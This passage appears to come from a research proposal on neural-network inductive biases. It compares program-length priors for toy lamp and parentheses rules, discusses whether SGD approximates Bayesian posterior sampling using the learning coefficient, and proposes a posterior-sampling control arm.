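A program-length prediction is testable only if researchers fix the language first. For the lamps, one suitable language has four instructions of 2 bits each. FLIP reverses the answer if the current lamp is lit, NEXT moves to the next lamp, REPEAT returns to the start of the program if any lamps remain, and STOP ends it. The program for the whole-row rule is FLIP NEXT REPEAT STOP, which is 8 bits long.

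An obvious program for the two-lamp rule walks to lamp 3, flips, walks to lamp 6 and flips again. It takes eight instructions, or 16 bits. But NEXT NEXT FLIP NEXT REPEAT STOP takes only 12 bits. It reads every third lamp, which in a row of eight means lamps 3 and 6. People can easily miss such shortcuts, so a computer should list all programs in order of length and run each one on all 256 patterns. This is trivial here because there are only 364 programs of up to six instructions. A language with 16 different instructions would have about 171 million programs of exactly eight instructions, which is still manageable.

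Some programs never stop. For example, FLIP REPEAT STOP stays on the first lamp forever. The search therefore needs a time limit, and it returns the shortest program that finishes within that limit. For a longer rule, the search may find nothing, which gives only a lower bound on the rule's length.

The second language could consist of expressions, with 3 bits for each operation or lamp number. "Parity of row" takes 6 bits and "differ 3 6" takes 9, so the whole-row rule is shorter by 4 bits in the first language and by 3 in the second. The order would reverse in a language that had to name every lamp, because the whole-row rule would need 24 bits of lamp numbers and the two-lamp rule only 6. A defender who thinks that such a language suits a network without loops should propose it before training, along with its predictions for all 12 pairs.

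Researchers could measure how much the two languages disagree by finding the lengths of 50 other lamp rules in both and comparing the gaps for all 1,225 pairs. The invariance theorem offers little help here, because it covers only universal languages and its constant can exceed the length of either rule. If the gap in one language often differed from the gap in the other by 6 bits, a 3-bit or 4-bit advantage would be too small to use. Researchers would then need to add lamps to the two-lamp rule's list, at 3 bits per lamp in the expression language.

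Program length fails this test of agreement for the parentheses rules, because the equal-count rule is shorter in Python and the nesting rule is shorter in the deletion language. The sample-size sweep can still use that task, since the prediction of a flat share doesn't depend on which rule is shorter.

### When training dynamics decide

Both measures may matter little if SGD doesn't behave like a Bayesian learner. *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost* (2021), by Mingard and colleagues, was an early test of whether it does, and Wang and Murfet cite it as evidence that SGD finds the solutions the posterior favours. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), Chen and colleagues proposed a weaker link, the "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis". As Elliott and colleagues describe it, whenever training jumps from one plateau to another, the posterior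 should also switch between the corresponding regions at some sample size. SGD need not make the switch at the same sample size or in the same share of runs. Chen and colleagues found jumps with a rising LLC in small autoencoders. This supports the predicted order in which solutions appear, but the proposed experiments depend on how likely each solution is.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) argues that the strong claim, that training samples from the posterior, is likely false for real networks. Langevin sampling would satisfy the claim in principle, but only after unrealistically long runs. SGD has the further problem that its distribution is not Bayesian on small scales.

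In *Almost Bayesian* (2025), researchers trained many identical networks on a simple two-class dataset, grouped the solutions into clusters, and compared the share of SGD runs in each cluster with a posterior they approximated by SGLD. The SGD solutions tended to have low LLCs. But their shares matched the posterior only after tempering, an adjustment that reshapes the probabilities, with a parameter of 0.5 that the researchers chose by fit. This result is encouraging for the learning coefficient as a rough guide. In the proposed experiments, though, researchers who refit the tempering parameter for each task could miss a wrong prediction about how fast the odds change, so they should fit it on one task and keep it fixed for the others.

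Gradient descent and the posterior can also disagree because, as *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out, the order of two limits can matter. Running noisy training forever and then reducing the noise to zero gives the solution the posterior favors. If the noise is removed first, training forever gives the solution that gradient descent reaches from its starting point. The three gates are a simple case, where the noiseless limit depends entirely on which side of 2/3 a weight starts.

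Early shortcuts are another way the training path can matter. Li and colleagues saved checkpoints of their one-layer parentheses networks trained without weight decay. Networks that ended with the equal-count rule had often passed through a stage in which they seemed to classify the left-out strings by the first symbol alone. Neither a program-length prior nor the learning coefficient describes how such a stage affects what the network learns next.

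Researchers can test whether the training path affects which rule a network learns by changing only the speed of learning. Gibson and colleagues did this for in-context learning by scaling down the gradient for one part of the network. In the parentheses task, scaling down the gradient for the second layer should slow learning of the nested rule in particular, because networks seem to need more than one layer to learn it. If a much smaller share of networks then learned the nested rule, how easily training reaches each rule would explain at least part of the outcome.

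### A control arm that samples the posterior

Each experiment should include an arm that samples weights from the posterior instead of training with SGD, using the same network, data and prior. If the SGD runs use weight decay, for example, the prior should be the matching Gaussian. Without this arm, a failed prediction could mean either that SGD doesn't follow the posterior or that the estimate of the learning coefficient λ was wrong.

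Counting where a few Langevin chains end is not enough. In the three-gate network, the peak between the two forms is 0.022 high. At n = 100, this makes the weights at the top about nine times less probable than those at either solution, so a chain can cross it. At n = 10,000, the factor is about e^219, and no chain will cross. The counts would then reflect where the chains started, which is the flaw the control is supposed to detect in SGD.

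For the gates, researchers can compute the two shares by numerical integration instead of sampling. For larger networks, they can estimate the free energy of each solution separately, so no chain has to cross from one solution to the other. One method starts with a narrow Gaussian of exactly known total weight around the solution and turns it into the posterior in small steps, adding up the change in free energy at each step. The result includes the constant terms that λ log n omits, so it predicts the odds and not just their growth. As with the LLC estimates, researchers would have to confirm on withheld inputs that the samples still follow the original rule.

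Ji and colleagues sampled the posterior directly, running four chains for each target. They accepted a result only if the chains agreed closely and contained the equivalent of at least 400 independent draws. Of 630 comparisons, 405 passed. The failures were concentrated at the highest inverse temperatures, where the posterior is narrow enough for λ to matter, and in the largest regions. A control arm needs similar checks and may fail in the same places, although small networks should be easier to sample. If it fails the checks, it can't show whether SGD follows the posterior.
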